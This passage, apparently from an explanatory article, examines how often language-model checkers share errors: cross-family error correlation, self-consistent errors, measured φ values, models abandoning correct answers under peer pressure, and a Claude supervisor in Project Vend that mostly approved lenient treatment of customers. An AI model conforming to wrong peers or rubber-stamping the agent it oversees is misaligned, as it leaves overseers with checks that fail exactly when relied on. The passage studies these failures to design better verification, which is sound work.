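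Models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often on Helm and 6.6 points more often on Hugging Face. Models with the same architecture, or basic design, agreed 7.6 points more often on Hugging Face, where this information was available. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13.5 points more often on Helm and about 5 points more often on Hugging Face. More accurate models still agreed more often after the researchers accounted for shared companies and, on Hugging Face, shared architectures.

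The finding is awkward for a company that wants to pair the two best models it can buy. But part of it may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, because good models will tend to agree on the right answer and the study will count this as a shared error. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, without multiple-choice options, and the models' differences from human ratings were again strongly correlated.

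Kim, Garg and colleagues then used some of the models to grade the others. The graders overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. They underrated stronger models because they sometimes marked correct answers as wrong. A reviewing model can make both mistakes, so its approval rate is a poor substitute for a count of actual errors.

### Errors that a model repeats

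A second result seems to suggest the opposite. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They asked each question once in the standard way and 15 more times with some randomness, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Meta's Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

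The 60% and the 9.6% can both be true because they have different denominators. Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only questions on which both models were wrong. Tan and colleagues counted every question on which the first model was consistently wrong, including those that the second model answered correctly. If the second model were wrong on a hypothetical 16% of these questions, and gave the same wrong answer as the first on 60% of those, the result would be 9.6%.

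Tan and colleagues also set a stricter standard, requiring the second model to repeat the error every time. Their questions had no answer options, so many more wrong answers were possible. The 9.6% could therefore be well above chance, and it describes only one pair of models. The result is reasonable evidence that a second model often gets right what the first consistently gets wrong, but not that their errors are independent.

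The study gives a better reason not to rely on asking the same model repeatedly. One common detection method treats variation among a model's answers as a sign of error. It detected inconsistent errors well but was about as good as guessing on self-consistent ones, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

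Tan and colleagues improved detection by also using the internal signals of a second model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector's score for answers from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.825 to 0.879 with Llama3.1-70B as the second model. It rose to 0.869 with Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B. As in the experiments with reviewers, much of the gain may have come from using a stronger model rather than one from a different family.

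### Measurements from 2026

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ directly. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the average φ between two models' errors was 0.39. At that φ, two checkers that each miss 10% of cases would both miss the same 4.5%.

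The average correlation between two models' errors (φ) was only slightly lower for models from different developers (about 0.39) than for models from the same developer (about 0.44). The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Kohli estimates that *k* models are worth *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent votes, which gives 2.2 for the nine models and would give 1.4 for two. The majority vote never clearly beat the best single model.

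Many of the items were ambiguous. If all nine models read a sentence in a defensible way that most people did not, this counted as nine errors. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the average φ was 0.44 on another test, where the models had to pick the better of two responses and the majority was right 93% of the time.

In programming, mixing models appears to help more. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems and combined their programs in groups of three. Groups that mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 27% for groups from a single model. Failures were more alike on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

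Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, whereas Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors. The first team recorded which tests a program failed, and the second recorded which wrong option a model chose. A company can't infer from either study whether stronger models' errors will be more or less correlated on its own work.

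The highest correlations come from forecasting, but they are the hardest to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Even sensible forecasters would have correlated errors on such questions. If two of them give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are wrong by the same amount, although both forecasts may have been reasonable. So these figures shouldn't go into the joint miss formula.

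Two checkers can fail on the same cases even when the second is not an ordinary language model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialised decision models that graded the same material. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Possible causes include that every judge read literally, that the instructions left out some conventions, and that the judges had similar training.

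These measurements make the manufacturer's assumption look optimistic. If the second model reads the other 16 payments correctly, four shared mistakes correspond to a φ of about 0.11, and 15 shared mistakes to about 0.44. The average of 0.39 is much closer to 0.44. But reading an amount from an invoice is simpler than judging an ambiguous sentence, so the manufacturer's φ could be lower.

### Agreement that comes from reading other answers

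Two models can also fail together because one has read the other's answer. Conformity is the tendency to drop one's own answer in favour of the group's. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested for this by giving models reasoning questions after six other agents had all chosen the same wrong answer. On average, five large models then gave wrong answers to 23.5% of the questions they had answered correctly alone.

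This rose to 31.3% when the six agents had given correct answers in earlier rounds. It was highest, at 47.2%, when the six had been wrong in earlier rounds and were now right. The models apparently rejected an answer they would have given by themselves because the group had been wrong before. Either a good or a bad record can therefore mislead a model.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, found that models conformed more when more participants agreed on a wrong answer. But in a test with Llama-3-8B, adding participants who gave a variety of wrong answers had little effect. Models were also more likely to conform when they had initially been less confident. Llama-3-8B tended to conform more in subjects where it was less accurate, which is where an independent second answer would be most useful (the correlation between accuracy and conformity across 57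 exam subjects was −0.777).

Larger models are less likely to adopt their peers' wrong answers. In Weng and colleagues' test, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 gave up 95.3% of its correct answers, compared with 28.9% for the 72-billion-parameter version. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that when all seven peers were wrong, the average conformity rate was 27.8% for models with up to 4 billion parameters and 7.1% for those with at least 27 billion. One peer with the right answer reduced the large models' rate to 6.0% but did not help the small models, which mostly kept the wrong answer until about half of their peers had dropped it. A company that uses small models therefore can't expect one dissenting agent to correct a group discussion.

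Conformity adds to any correlation the models' errors already have. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors, and their misses have a φ of 0.3 when they work separately. Then 3.7% of errors get past both, and the second checker catches 6.3% that the first missed. If reading the first checker's verdict made the second miss a quarter of the errors it would otherwise have caught this way, the joint miss rate would rise to about 5.3%. A quarter is close to Weng and colleagues' average, but six agents exert more pressure than one, so a single verdict may have a smaller effect.

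### Answering before seeing the other answers

The simplest remedy is blind answering, in which each model answers before it sees the others' answers. If the agents in the AI Village had reported separately on the contact list, their reports might have shown that only o3 knew of it.

Blind answering works only if software records the first answers and uses them. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), each model answered alone, then learned that several peers unanimously preferred another answer, and answered again. Models still abandoned correct first answers. If the manufacturer let its two models discuss an invoice and kept only the final answer, it could lose the initial disagreement that would have warned the finance staff.

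Discussion can also help, because a model that is wrong can learn from a peer that is right. The same study measured how well models resisted wrong peers and accepted correct ones, and most remedies improved one but worsened the other. Having the model reason was the only remedy that improved both, and it did so on a selection of exam subjects. Zhu and colleagues reduced conformity by adding a devil's advocate, a participant that gives a different wrong answer, but did not measure this tradeoff.

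A company can keep most of the benefit of blind answering by storing both models' answers before letting them discuss the case. If one model then changes its answer, the software can still treat the case as a disagreement and send it to a person. Blind answering does not help with errors that both models would have made alone.

### A supervisor built on the same model

A company may want to use a second copy of its existing model as a supervisor. In the second phase of Project Vend, in which a Claude agent ran a small shop, Anthropic added a supervisor that also ran on Claude, partly because the agent gave away too much. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the supervisor approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

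The case shows that a separate role and title don't guarantee independent judgement. The shared model may not have caused this leniency, though, since a supervisor model from another company might have behaved similarly with the same instructions.

A supervisor can still be useful when it is a copy of the model it checks. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives reasons why a model can find errors in another copy's work. The model can compare several attempts and investigate where they differ, concentrate on one claim at a time, and look up evidence that the first copy never sought. Shared blind spots can remain when no copy examines a claim or when the available evidence can't settle it. In a shop, for example, a supervisor can check each price against what the item cost, but it is more likely to repeat the shopkeeper's mistakes when it judges whether a customer deserves a discount.

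### Measuring φ on a company's own tasks

A company can measure φ by giving two checkers the same set of known errors, without letting either see the other's findings. Song's experiment with 150 planted errors provides an example. In the first run, a fresh Claude session and GPT-5.4 produced these counts:

| | GPT-5.4 found it | GPT-5.4 missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude found it | 35 | 21 |
| Claude missed it | 29 | 65 |

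To get φ, multiply the two counts on which the checkers agree, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

φ = (35 × 65 − 21 × 29) ÷ √(56 × 94 × 64 × 86) ≈ 0.31

The two checkers missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been independent. This is a moderate correlation, and the much larger problem in this case was that each checker missed more than half of the errors. Song did not check by hand whether the software had matched the reviewers' comments to the right errors, so the exact value is uncertain.

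Planting 100 errors could show how many mistakes the manufacturer's controller catches, but the manufacturer would need a larger test to tell whether the two checkers' misses are correlated. If each checker misses 10% of 100 errors, both would miss the same error once on average if their misses were independent, and 3.7 times if the correlation (φ) were 0.3. Two joint misses would be consistent with either. With 500 errors, the expected numbers are 5 and 18.5, which are much easier to tell apart.

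The choice of errors to plant matters as much as their number. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker's misses must be measured on the generating model's own errors, because a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones this model tends to make. The manufacturer should therefore start by planting copies of real mistakes from its records, such as misread decimal commas, in other invoices. Invented errors are useful for rare cases missing from the records, but they may be easier to spot.

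The mix of easy and hard errors also affects φ. If both checkers catch every error in the easy half of a test, and each independently misses 20% of the hard half, then each misses 10% of all errors and 2% get past both. This gives a φ of 0.11, even though the checkers are independent within each half. Whatever the cause, the manufacturer can expect 2% of errors to get past both checkers in its actual work, provided that the test has the same mix of errors. It should also calculate the joint miss rate separately for each kind of error, since an average could hide one kind that both models nearly always miss.

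No practical test can prove that joint failures are extremely rare. To show with 95% confidence that two checkers jointly miss fewer than one error in 100,000, a company would need to test them on about 300,000 known errors without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, similarly argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. For its largest payments, the manufacturer therefore has to rely on checks that don't use a model's judgement, such as comparing the account number with the supplier database.

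For other payments, the test can change which second model the manufacturer chooses. Suppose its first checker misses 10% of errors. One candidate for the second checker also misses 10%, with a φ of 0.5, and another misses 15%, with a φ of 0.1. Both checkers would miss 5.5% of errors with the first candidate but only 2.6% with the second. The second candidate would therefore be the better choice, even though it misses more errors on its own, as long as it didn't raise too many false alarms.
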